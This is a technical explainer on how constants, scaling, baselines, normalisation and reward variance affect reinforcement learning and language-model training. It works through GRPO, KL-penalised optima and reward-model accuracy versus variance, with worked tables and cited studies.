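According to Turner, adding a constant to the rewards or multiplying them by a positive number sometimes leaves the learned policies unchanged. Whether it does depends on whether the task ends, how the algorithm uses the rewards, and which policy produced the training data.

### Endless tasks and episodes

If a task never ends, adding c to the reward at every step adds c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ) to every return. Since every return rises by the same amount (100 when γ is 0.99 and c is 1), the ranking of policies stays the same. Adding the constant is equivalent to potential-based shaping with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state.

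In an episode of T steps, the same change adds c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), or cT without discounting. A positive constant therefore favours long episodes and a negative one favours short episodes. Suppose a learner in a maze can reach the exit after 20 steps for a reward of 10, fall into a pit after 2 steps for nothing, or wander until the time limit at step 100 for nothing. Without discounting, the returns are:

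| Route | Original return | 1 added per step | 1 subtracted per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit after 20 steps | 10 | 30 | −10 |
| Pit after 2 steps | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Wander for 100 steps | 0 | 100 | −100 |

The exit is best under the original reward, wandering is best after the addition, and the pit is best after the subtraction.

Adding a constant to the reward is harmless if all episodes have the same length, or if the learner receives the constant once per episode and there is no discounting. Language model training usually meets the second condition, because the reward model scores only the complete output. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change how outputs rank, but adding 0.01 for every token would favour longer outputs.

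### Reward centering

Even in an endless task, adding a constant to rewards can slow learning. By Wiewiora's result, adding c to every reward has the same effect on a table-based Q-learner as lowering all its starting values by c/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.99 and the table starts at zero, adding 8 is like starting the table at −800 with the original rewards, and subtracting 8 is like starting it at 800. In Müller and Kudenko's grid tests, learning was slower when starting values were too low or too high.

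Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, proposed removing the constant automatically. The learner keeps an estimate of its average reward per step and subtracts it from each reward. The method rests on a decomposition of the value of a state under a policy:

value = (average reward)/(1 − γ) + relative value of the state + an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1

Only the relative values of states help the learner choose actions, but the constant that the average reward adds to every state's value can be much larger. Suppose a loop of three states gives a reward of 3 on one step and 0 on the other two, so the average reward is 1. At γ = 0.99, the values of the three states are about 101, 99 and 100. Subtracting the average reward from each reward changes these values to about 1, −1 and 0, so a 1 per cent estimation error no longer hides the differences between states.

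Naik and colleagues tested this on a queue, where the learner accepts or rejects jobs worth 1, 2, 4 or 8 points while a limited number of servers are free. The table shows the approximate size of the learner's Q-values for the states it visited late in training.

| Discount factor | Without centering | With centering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 27 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 268 | 0.4 |
| 0.999 | 1,434 | 0.5 |

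Without centering, performance got worse as the discount factor γ approached 1. Centering prevented this, so it helped most when γ was high. Ordinary Q-learning also behaved very differently depending on which constant (−8, −4, 4 or 8) was added to every reward, while the centered learner behaved much the same with all of them.

Centering does not extend to episodic problems. Naik and colleagues give the example of a grid where the learner receives a reward of −1 on each step until it reaches a goal. The average reward is −1, so subtracting it makes every reward 0 and all policies have the same return.

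In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) repeated the test with neural networks on 15 simulated robot tasks. They added 100 to every reward and subtracted it when measuring performance. The final result was worse in 59 of the 60 combinations of task and algorithm. On a task in which a humanoid robot had to run and restarted when it was about to fall, three of the four algorithms ended up worse than a policy that acts at random.

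They then added centering to each algorithm, without the extra 100. Gains are percentages of the original algorithm's lead over a random policy. The medians here come from Wan and colleagues' results for individual tasks.

| Algorithm | Mean gain over 15 tasks | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 51.2 | 10.2 |
| TD3 | 21.9 | 10.7 |
| SAC | 158.1 | 3.1 |
| PPO | 8.5 | 3.8 |

The mean gains overstate the typical benefit of centering. SAC gained 2,273 per cent on a swimming task, and without that task its mean gain is 7 per cent. On six Atari games, centering improved the DQN algorithm by 10.8 per cent on average. As in the smaller experiments, centering made the algorithms insensitive to constants added to the reward. Performance still fell when γ rose to 0.999, but less sharply than without centering.

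### Three ways to reward success

A constant affects policy gradient methods differently, because they multiply each update by a return instead of learning the return as a value. Adding c to the reward of a complete output is the same as lowering the baseline by c. Like the state-dependent baselines that come from shaping, a constant baseline changes the update from each sample but not the expected update, provided the current policy produced the data.

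Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and a checker marks each answer right or wrong. A developer could set the rewards for right and wrong answers to 1 and 0, 0 and −1, or 1 and −1. The first two schemes differ by a constant, and doubling the first and subtracting 1 gives the third, so all three rank policies the same way.

Without a baseline, however, rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure update the model only after a success, while rewards of 0 and −1 update it only after a failure. The table shows the updates for a model with two possible answers, where the probability of the right answer is p = 1/(1 + e^−θ) and training adjusts θ. At p = 0.1, the gradient of the log-probability is 0.9 for the right answer and −0.1 for the wrong one.

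| Rewards for right and wrong | Update after right | Update after wrong | Average update | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0 and −1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 1 and −1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

The first two rewards have the same average update, but the learner needs 81 times as many samples to estimate it from successes as to estimate it equally well from failures. At p = 0.9 the reverse is true. A real language model has very many possible wrong outputs, so making one less likely mostly makes other wrong outputs more likely. The average updates are still equal, but a failure is less informative than the table suggests.

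### Same noise, different outcomes

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed that baselines, which researchers had long treated as a way to reduce noise, also affect learning in other ways. They mostly studied natural policy gradient, a variant that, in their setting, divides each update by the probability of the action taken. The learner chose among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and began with a 0.6 per cent probability of choosing the best one.

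One experiment compared the baseline that gives the least variance with baselines 0.5 higher and 0.5 lower. The higher and lower baselines give the same variance. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best action, but some runs with each of the other two settled permanently on a worse action, worth 0.7.

A low baseline makes most updates positive, so an action becomes more likely just because the learner tried it. The learner then tries it again, which raises its probability further. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. A high baseline makes the learner less likely to repeat the action it just tried, which can slow learning but makes it harder to get stuck repeating one action.

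One experiment used a task with two actions worth 1 and 0 and set the baseline to −1, which is equivalent to rewards of 2 and 1. Between 5 and 22 per cent of runs converged to the worse action, and larger step sizes led to more failures. Plain policy gradient showed similar committal behaviour in experiments, but its updates are not divided by small probabilities, and the paper includes a convergence result in its favour.

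*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that natural policy gradient converges to an optimal policy when it uses the policy's value as the baseline. The baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive, not by reducing their variance, which is unbounded with or without it.

### Learning from successes or failures only

Recent work on language models examines whether they should learn mainly from right or from wrong outputs. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, the model imitates its own correct outputs as if they were human examples, with more weight on prompts it often solves. A related method, MaxRL, divides each update by the success rate, which removes this extra weight on easy prompts.

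*AGPO* (2026) describes Weighted-REINFORCE, which gives a reward of λ for a correct output and −1 for a wrong one. A small λ puts the emphasis on failures. But for any λ of zero or more, the expected update on fresh data is λ + 1 times the gradient of the success rate:

- The successes contribute λ times the gradient of p.
- The failures contribute −1 times the gradient of 1 − p, which is the gradient of p.

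With fresh data, λ therefore changes only the scale of the expected update. If it also changes which policy the model learns, the cause must be the limited number of samples, the size of the steps, or how the optimiser treats them.

These effects seem to matter in practice. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which penalising wrong outputs alone worked well, whether the model had one attempt at a problem or many. Rewarding correct outputs alone made the model's answers less diverse, probably because raising the probability of one sampled solution lowers the probability of other outputs, including other correct solutions.

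Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, found that emphasising failures also has drawbacks. They trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on programming problems, and multiplied the weight of failures by different values of 1/δ. Reducing this weight soon made the outputs more uniform. Increasing it sped up early learning, but later the reward declined and the models solved fewer problems when given 100 attempts. At that stage, up to 90 per cent of the change to the smaller model's parameters was in the output layer. The researchers' method, which adjusts the weighting during training, reached its peak accuracy earlier than the best fixed weighting did.

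This experiment changes the balance of successes and failures, but it also gives more weight to easy prompts, which may explain some of the effect. On average, the factor 1/δ multiplies the update for a prompt with success rate p by about 1 − p + p/δ. When δ is 0.5, this multiplier is 1.9 for a prompt that the model solves 90 per cent of the time and 1.1 for one that it solves 10 per cent of the time.

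Graded rewards can lead training to make a wrong output more likely. Many training programs sample a group of outputs for the same prompt and use their mean reward as the baseline. If four wrong outputs score −2, −2, −2 and −1, the mean is −1.75, so the last one gets an advantage of +0.75 and becomes more likely. That is correct if −1 really is better than −2, but Garg and colleagues argue that it is harmful when the grades can be trusted only to separate right from wrong. Their method never lets the baseline fall below the line between the two. If that line is at 0, the last output gets an advantage of −1 instead. Models they trained this way on programming did better on mathematics than models trained with the group mean, and those trained this way on mathematics also did better on programming.

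### Data from an older policy

A constant baseline drops out of the average only if the current policy π produced the outputs. Developers often reuse outputs from an older policy μ, because generating new ones is expensive. Subtracting a baseline c then adds the following term to the expected update:

−c · Σ μ(y) ∇ log π(y) = c · ∇KL(μ‖π)

KL(μ‖π) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π is from μ. Its gradient is zero when the two policies are the same. When they differ, a positive baseline pushes the model away from the old policy and a negative one pulls it back, as *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) points out.

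Suppose the old policy gave the right answer half the time and the current one gives it 90 per cent of the time. The table uses the same two-answer model, with rewards of 2 and 1 added.

| Rewards for right and wrong | Average update on new data | Average update on old data | Final success rate on old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.09 | 0.05 | approaches 1 |
| 0 and −1 | 0.09 | 0.45 | approaches 1 |
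| 1 and −1 | 0.18 | 0.50 | approaches 1 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.09 | −0.35 | 2/3 |

With rewards of 2 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, training on the old data lowers the model's success rate to two thirds, because the model learns to imitate the old outputs in proportion to their rewards. Training on new data with the same rewards would keep raising the success rate.

Negative rewards cause the opposite problem. On old data, the update from a wrong output does not fade as the model stops producing it, so it can keep pushing the model's parameters to extremes until the text degenerates. On school mathematics problems, Le Roux and colleagues found that plain policy gradient with rewards of 1 and −1 lost much of its accuracy as the data aged. To prevent this, they multiply each failure's update by π(y)/μ(y), capped at 1. In the example, this ratio is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the wrong answer, and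 it shrinks further as the answer becomes rarer.

A simpler remedy is to lower the baseline. In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) subtract an adjustable number V from each reward. If right outputs earn 1 and wrong outputs earn 0, a V of 0.5 gives them weights of 0.5 and −0.5, while a V of 0.2 gives them 0.8 and −0.2. Lowering V to 0.2 is the same as giving failures a quarter of the weight of successes and adjusting the learning rate. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, a 2026 paper on old negative samples, notes that lowering the baseline and scaling down failures are closely related when rewards are binary.

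*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that lowering the baseline below the group mean adds a term that trains the policy to imitate the older policy's outputs. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, prove that this term can make learning from limited data safer. Their guarantee for the group-mean baseline requires data that cover every policy the learner might consider. With a slightly lower baseline and a KL penalty, the learner does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies poorly.

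### Multiplying rewards

Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on plain policy gradient as multiplying the learning rate by ten. Most developers instead use an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. Both the first average and the square root become ten times as large, so the factor cancels, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

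Even with Adam, other parts of the program can make the scale of the rewards matter. Many programs shorten any gradient above a maximum length, say 1. If two batches have gradients of length 0.2 and 4, the program shortens the second to 1, so it counts five times as much as the first. With rewards ten times as large, the lengths are 2 and 40. The program shortens both to 1, so the batches count equally, and Adam cannot restore the original difference.

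PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, instead stops reinforcing an output once its probability has changed by more than a set amount, such as 20 per cent, since the data were collected. This limit does not depend on the reward, but larger steps reach it sooner.

Some programs clip the rewards themselves. Wan and colleagues note that training on Atari games usually replaces each reward with its sign, so 10 points and 200 points both become 1. This non-linear change can alter the ranking of policies.

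### The optimum under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, the scale of the rewards affects even the policy in the limit. For a single prompt, training maximises the expected reward minus β · KL(π‖π_ref), where π_ref is the starting model. The best policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short:

1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.
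2. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*).
3. The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the best policy.

Adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt multiplies every exp(r/β) by the same factor, which cancels when dividing by the normalizing constant Z. Multiplying the rewards by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. If the starting model gives a right answer 10 per cent of the time, the rewards are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 1, then the optimal trained model gives a right answer about 23 per cent of the time. Doubling the rewards raises this to about 45 per cent.

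| Rewards multiplied by | Equivalent β for the original rewards | Success rate at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 45% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 94% |

All three versions of the reward rank policies alike by expected reward, but the penalty does not scale with the reward, so the policy with the best balance of the two changes. The earlier example with a bonus for randomness is the same calculation with a starting model that picks every action equally often. A developer who replaces a reward model with one that has a wider range of scores must raise β in proportion to get the same final policy.

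The formula also shows how training on old data can work with a KL penalty. By step 1, the penalised reward at the optimal policy π*, r(y) − β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)), equals β log Z for every output. If the program subtracts the mean penalised reward, every advantage is zero at π*, whichever policy generated the outputs, so training can stop changing the policy there.

Cao and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of updates, the only alternative is to reweight each complete output by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies. That ratio is a product of per-token ratios, and its variance typically grows exponentially with the length of the output. When training uses old data without this reweighting, choosing a different constant as the baseline therefore changes where training converges.

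### Normalisation in GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models to reason, removes both the constant and the scale. It samples k outputs to a prompt and gives output j the advantage

Aⱼ = (rⱼ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so the advantages are 1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. Rewards of 60, 50, 50 and 50 give the same advantages. If all rewards in a group are equal, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

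The group mean includes the output's own reward, so it is not quite a valid baseline. *GradAlign* (Yang, Du et al., 2026) shows that this only shrinks the update. Before division by the standard deviation, the update for a group of k outputs is (1 − 1/k) times what it would be if the baseline were the mean of the other outputs, or three quarters for a group of four.

In the version of GRPO that Yang and colleagues describe, the KL penalty is outside the normalised advantage, so multiplying all rewards by c does not change the balance between reward and penalty. This version therefore does not have the dependence on scale shown in the previous table.

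The normalisation also cancels differences that matter. It gives a prompt whose outputs score 0.50 and 0.51 as much weight as one whose outputs score 0 and 1, so noise in the reward model can count as much as a real difference in quality. It cancels a scale factor that varies from prompt to prompt, as in the earlier example of mathematics and poetry prompts, so GRPO can train the same way under two rewards that rank policies differently.

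Yang and colleagues prove that, with binary rewards, normalisation preserves the direction of the expected update for each prompt on fresh data. But it changes the update's size, and so how much each prompt contributes to training. In large groups, the update for a prompt with success rate p is the gradient of p divided by √(p(1 − p)). Normalisation therefore doubles the update at a success rate of 50 per cent and multiplies it by about ten at 1 per cent.

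Summed over all prompts, these GRPO updates raise the average of 2 · arcsin(√p), where p is the success rate on a prompt, instead of the average success rate. Suppose one model never solves the first of two prompts and solves the second 50 per cent of the time, while another model solves each 24 per cent of the time. The first model has the higher average success rate (25 per cent against 24), but the second has the higher average of 2 · arcsin(√p) (1.02 against 0.79).

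With more than two reward levels, normalisation can change the gradient's direction even for a single prompt. Yang and colleagues give a counterexample with three outputs worth 0, 1 and 3, a model that picks each a third of the time, and groups of two. The middle output's reward is below the average of 4/3, so the true gradient makes it less likely. But when the two outputs in a group differ, normalisation gives the better one +1 and the worse one −1. The middle output is paired with the worst as often as with the best, so its expected change is zero.

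| Output | Reward | True gradient | Expected GRPO update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | −4/9 | −2/9 |
| Middle | 1 | −1/9 | 0 |
| Best | 3 | 5/9 | 2/9 |

The distortion depends on the group size. As groups grow, the standard deviation of their rewards settles at a fixed number, and dividing by it no longer changes the gradient's direction. In groups of two, only the order of the rewards matters, so reward A from the first section (0, 1 and 3) and reward B (0, 2 and 3) would produce exactly the same GRPO updates, even though B's true gradient makes the middle output more likely.

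## The same ranking of outputs with different gaps between rewards

Two reward models are trajectory-order equivalent if they rank the outputs to every prompt identically. They can still train a language model differently, because most training methods depend on the gaps between rewards as well as their order. GRPO with groups of two is an exception, since it uses only the order.

### One ranking, two directions

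Suppose a language model has three possible outputs to a prompt. It starts with a 50 per cent chance of writing the worst, 49 per cent for the middle one and 1 per cent for the best. Reward A gives these outputs 0, 0.99 and 1, and reward B gives them 0, 0.01 and 1. Both rank the outputs in the same order, but A scores the middle output almost as high as the best, while B scores it almost as low as the worst.

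A softmax policy stores a number for each output, its logit, and makes the output's probability proportional to the exponential of that number. A step of exact policy gradient changes each logit by the learning rate times

probability of the output × (its reward − the current expected reward)

At the start, the expected reward is 0.495 under A and 0.015 under B. With a learning rate of 1, the first step is as follows.

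| Output | Starting probability | Change in logit under A | Change in logit under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.50 | −0.248 | −0.0075 |
| Middle | 0.49 | +0.243 | −0.0024 |
| Best | 0.01 | +0.005 | +0.0099 |

Reward A moves probability from the worst output to the middle one. Under B the middle output scores below average, so its logit falls. (Its probability still rises by a trace, because the worst output's logit falls further.)

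These directions lead to very different training runs. With tiny exact steps and no KL penalty, the best output passes 50 per cent probability under B after about 70 units of training time, where one unit equals one step at a learning rate of 1. Under A, the middle output first takes almost all the probability. The best output drops from 1 per cent to about 0.003 per cent and passes 50 per cent only after almost 4 million units.

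Whether that delay matters depends on which reward matches the real goal. A model that always writes the middle output earns 0.99 out of 1 under A but only 0.01 under B, which is less than it earned before training. Both rewards rank the outputs the same way, so the ranking can't determine which one is right.

The first step of training on A raises B's expected reward about eight times as fast as a step on B does, because it makes the middle output much more common. B's expected reward then peaks at about 0.016, and within ten units of training time it is below its starting value. A ranks all three outputs correctly, even though an early gain followed by a decline usually suggests that the training reward ranks some outputs wrongly.

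### Why low reward variance slows training

The two rewards also differ in reward variance, which is the average squared distance between an output's reward and the expected reward under the current policy. Equivalently, it is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two outputs sampled independently from that policy. At the start, the variance is 0.245 under A and 0.010 under B. It is low under B because the only large gap is between the best output and the other two, and the model almost never writes the best output.

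Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study how this quantity limits the speed of training. The starting point is a formula for the gradient of the expected reward:

gradient = average of (reward − expected reward) × ∇ log π(y)

If likely outputs all have nearly the same reward, the first factor is close to zero for almost every sample. More precisely, the length of the gradient is at most the standard deviation of the reward times the typical length of ∇ log π(y). So when the variance is small, the objective is flat, and small changes to the model's parameters hardly change its expected reward.

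A flat start alone does not prove that training is slow, because the gradient could grow quickly after a few steps. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that the higher derivatives of the objective are small too. The parameters then stay near their starting point for a long time. The result is a lower bound on the time t needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount:

t ≥ C / (average reward variance at the start)^(1/3)

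The average is over the training prompts, and C depends on the size of the desired gain, the KL coefficient, the maximum length of outputs and how sensitive the network is to its parameters. The bound holds for the gain in any reward, including the true reward that the reward model approximates. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. For policies that store a separate logit for each output, the proof gives a stronger bound with the power 1/2.

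This is a minimum, so a high variance does not guarantee fast progress towards the best output. In the example, A has 25 times the variance of B, and its own expected reward rises about 760 times as fast at the first step, but training with A then stalls at the middle output.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of output pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so A and B are both perfectly accurate if either is the true reward.

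Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to produce a given gain in true reward, while a very inaccurate one produces it quickly. The slow reward model in their proof gives every output a score between 0 and some tiny number, in the correct order. The fast one gives the highest score to one good output and ranks almost all other pairs wrongly. With a million possible outputs, its accuracy can be as low as two in a million. It still works because that one output is better than the average output of the model being trained, and the time needed is at most inversely proportional to the output's starting probability.

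The slow reward model in this proof could be the true reward multiplied by a tiny number. With exact gradients and no KL penalty, a higher learning rate would make up for the small scale. But Razin and colleagues point out that low variance doesn't have to come from the scale. A reward model can give nearly equal scores to everything the policy is likely to write and a much higher score to something it rarely writes. Reward B does this, and its scores run from 0 to 1, as A's do.

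A further theorem shows that no ranking of reward models can be right for every language model, because how well a reward model works for training depends on the starting policy. Suppose there are two good outputs, and each of two reward models gives a high score to only one of them. A language model that almost never writes the output favoured by the first reward model gets hardly any signal from it, but may learn quickly from the second. For a language model that instead almost never writes the output favoured by the second, the first reward model works better.

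The variance also depends on the policy. If the starting probabilities were 1, 49 and 50 per cent instead of 50, 49 and 1, the variances would swap exactly, to 0.010 under A and 0.245 under B.

### The experiments with Pythia and Llama

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They used ArmoRM, a publicly available reward model, as the true reward so they could measure true gains without human judges. They trained five other reward models to imitate ArmoRM on comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset. For each model, they replaced a different share of the outputs in those comparisons with Pythia's own, from none to all.

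They also built a reward model with perfect accuracy and low variance by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half the prompts. Then they trained Pythia on UltraFeedback prompts with RLOO, a policy gradient method whose baseline for each output is the mean reward of the other outputs for the same prompt.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs |
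|---|---|---|---|
| 100% Pythia outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM (the true reward) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM with half the prompts scaled down | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The variances are comparable because Razin and colleagues first scaled each model's scores to a standard deviation of 1 over 5,000 outputs, ten for each of 500 prompts. The table gives the average variance within a prompt, which is therefore the share of the total variance that comes from differences between outputs to the same prompt. Only these differences can train the language model to produce one output rather than another. For ArmoRM this share is about a quarter, and the rest comes from differences between prompts.

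The perfectly accurate model with low variance raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate models. During the first couple of epochs, training on an imitation of ArmoRM even raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. This lead disappeared with longer training, as the true reward levelled off sooner under less accurate models and could fall when Pythia exploited their errors. Accurate reward models also achieved the same true reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy.

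After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and at 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy on Pythia's own outputs correlated at −0.28 with the true gain. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the true gain, 0.94. But there were only six reward models, and one combined perfect accuracy with low variance by design, so the negative correlation may not hold elsewhere. In repeats with the smaller Pythia-1B, the correlation between variance and true gain was only 0.26 to 0.41.

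The experiment also differs from the three-output example. Scaling down the rewards on half the prompts preserves the proportions between the gaps within each prompt and mostly just stops the model from learning on those prompts, whereas Reward B compresses one gap within a prompt and widens another. The result for the low-variance model is therefore evidence about unequal weights on prompts, as in the earlier case of mathematics and poetry, rather than about the shape of the reward within a prompt.

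Another experiment used four public reward models and several language models. The table shows the gain in true reward for three of these, with each reward model's score on RewardBench, a test of accuracy.

| Reward model (RewardBench score) | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (90.9) | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B (88.4) | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
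| RM-Tulu-V2-8B (74.5) | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

A different reward model came first in each column, though the lead for Pythia-1B is within the noise. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance with all three language models and produced the largest gains in its own score. Those gains did not carry over to the true reward, because high variance helps only if the reward model is roughly accurate, and RM-Gemma-2B was not.

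The theorems simplify training by assuming exact gradients and very small steps. The two comparisons between reward models also assume a policy with a separate logit for every output, whereas a language model shares its parameters among all outputs. The experiments drop these assumptions, but they use small models and stop after a few epochs. They therefore show which reward model speeds up early training more, but not which would do better in a long run.

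### Ways to widen the gaps

Multiplying all rewards by ten raises their variance a hundredfold, but it also multiplies the sampling noise in the gradient by ten. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that scaling did not change the pattern of their results. They suggest training the reward model to leave a larger margin between good and bad outputs.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) proposes one such method. It uses labels for which of two outputs is better, and also labels for which of two preferences is stronger. The reward model must then give the stronger preference a larger gap than the weaker one. A ranking of outputs contains no information about the size of gaps, so these extra labels give the method a basis for widening some gaps and not others.

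A developer can also choose the training prompts instead of changing the reward. *MMR1* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the expected improvement from a step of plain policy gradient on a prompt has a lower bound proportional to the prompt's reward variance, and uses this to select prompts. For right-or-wrong rewards, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so it is highest for prompts the model solves half the time.

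Normalising rewards within a group, as GRPO does, equalises their overall spread but preserves the relative sizes of the gaps. *RRC* (2026) makes this point when it argues that reward models for GRPO need well-calibrated differences as well as the right order. If a group contains each of the three outputs once, the advantages are −1.41, 0.70 and 0.72 under A, and −0.72, −0.70 and 1.41 under B, so the middle output is still reinforced under A and penalised under B.

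### What the ranking guarantees

Some methods use only the ranking. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N outputs and the program returns the one with the highest reward, without any training. Two reward models that rank all outputs alike always pick the same one, so the gaps between rewards have no effect. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is therefore always optimal for best-of-N.

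In the example, best-of-16 returns the best output whenever it appears among the 16 samples. The chance of this is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15 per cent, under both A and B.

For training with a KL penalty, the ranking gives a weaker guarantee. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, prove that if a reward preserves the true order of outputs, the policy that maximises it under the penalty has a higher true reward than the starting policy. The theorem requires that the starting policy can produce every output and that at least two outputs differ in true reward. The argument is short:

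1. By the earlier formula, the optimal policy multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(r/β)/Z, where r is the training reward.
2. This factor rises with r, so it also rises with the true reward.
3. The change in expected true reward equals the covariance, under the starting policy, between the true reward and this factor. Two quantities that rise together have a positive covariance.

The argument applies to each prompt separately, so it also covers rewards that widen the gaps on some prompts and narrow them on others. But it does not establish how large the improvement is. The following figures are for the example with β at 0.5.

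| | Start | Optimum under A | Optimum under B | Best of 16, either reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the worst output | 50% | 12% | 47% | 0% |
| Probability of the middle output | 49% | 86% | 47% | 85% |
| Probability of the best output | 1% | 2% | 7% | 15% |
| Expected reward by A | 0.495 | 0.870 | 0.530 | 0.991 |
| Expected reward by B | 0.015 | 0.027 | 0.073 | 0.157 |

Training on either reward raises the expected value of both, as the theorem implies. But if A is the true reward, training on B brings less than a tenth of the gain that training on A would.

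The theorem describes the exact optimum, not the policies that training passes through before reaching it. It is therefore compatible with the result of Razin and colleagues, since a reward can have a better optimum that training takes arbitrarily long to reach. It is also compatible with the run on A without a penalty, in which B's expected reward is below its starting value for most of the run.

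Nishimori and colleagues use the guarantee to justify a training method that gives up on the sizes of gaps. Their aim is to cope with wrong labels in the comparisons. They use a symmetric loss, for which the loss on a gap z and the loss on the opposite gap −z always add up to the same constant K. If a fraction ε of labels is flipped at random, the average loss becomes

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK

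As long as ε is below one half, the same reward minimises the loss with and without the wrong labels. Minimising such a loss recovers the true order of the outputs but not the true gaps between their rewards.

In a test on UltraFeedback, they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. A judge model preferred its answers to the reference answers 63.3 per cent of the time with a symmetric loss and 60.3 per cent with the usual logistic loss. After they flipped 40 per cent of the labels, the figures were 60.7 and 55.5 per cent. When labels are this noisy, a method that ranks outputs correctly but ignores the size of the gaps between rewards can be the better choice.

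### Errors that do no harm, and errors that help

A correct ranking does not guarantee that a reward will train a policy well, and a reward with errors may still do so. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies reward errors by their effect on policy gradient.

Some reward errors do little harm. If an output scores below the model's current average, training generally pushes it down, whether its score is slightly too low or far too low. Errors on outputs that the model almost never writes also matter little at first, even with exact gradients, because each output's contribution is multiplied by its probability. The guarantee that these errors matter little weakens quickly as training continues, because it requires the output's probability to be exponentially small in the length of training.

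Other errors in the reward speed up training. Shang and colleagues consider a best output, a mediocre one and several bad ones, and compare training on the true reward with training on a copy that gives the mediocre output the lowest score. Training on the true reward can take arbitrarily longer if the best output is rare enough at the start. As under reward A, the mediocre output is much more common than the best one, so its logit grows faster even though its reward is lower. The best output becomes rarer until the mediocre one has nearly all the probability. Almost every sample then gets the same reward, so the gradient nearly vanishes.

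The copy in this theorem changes the ranking or creates ties. Reward B shows that a designer can get a similar benefit without doing either, by lowering the middle output's reward to just above the worst output's. But this helps only if the best output is what the designer really wants. Shang and colleagues measure success by how close the true reward gets to its highest possible value, so 0.99 may or may not count as failure.

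The proof treats outputs as unrelated, so learning to write one does not directly affect the others. In a language model, outputs share features. If the mediocre output resembles the best one, learning it doesn't necessarily delay learning the best one, but if their features conflict, training may never reach the best output.

#### Partial credit

Partial credit is a practical case. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on prompts with two formatting constraints. One scheme gave 0.5 for each constraint an answer satisfied, and the other gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. When the model already satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. When the constraints were about equally hard at the start, both schemes tended to work.

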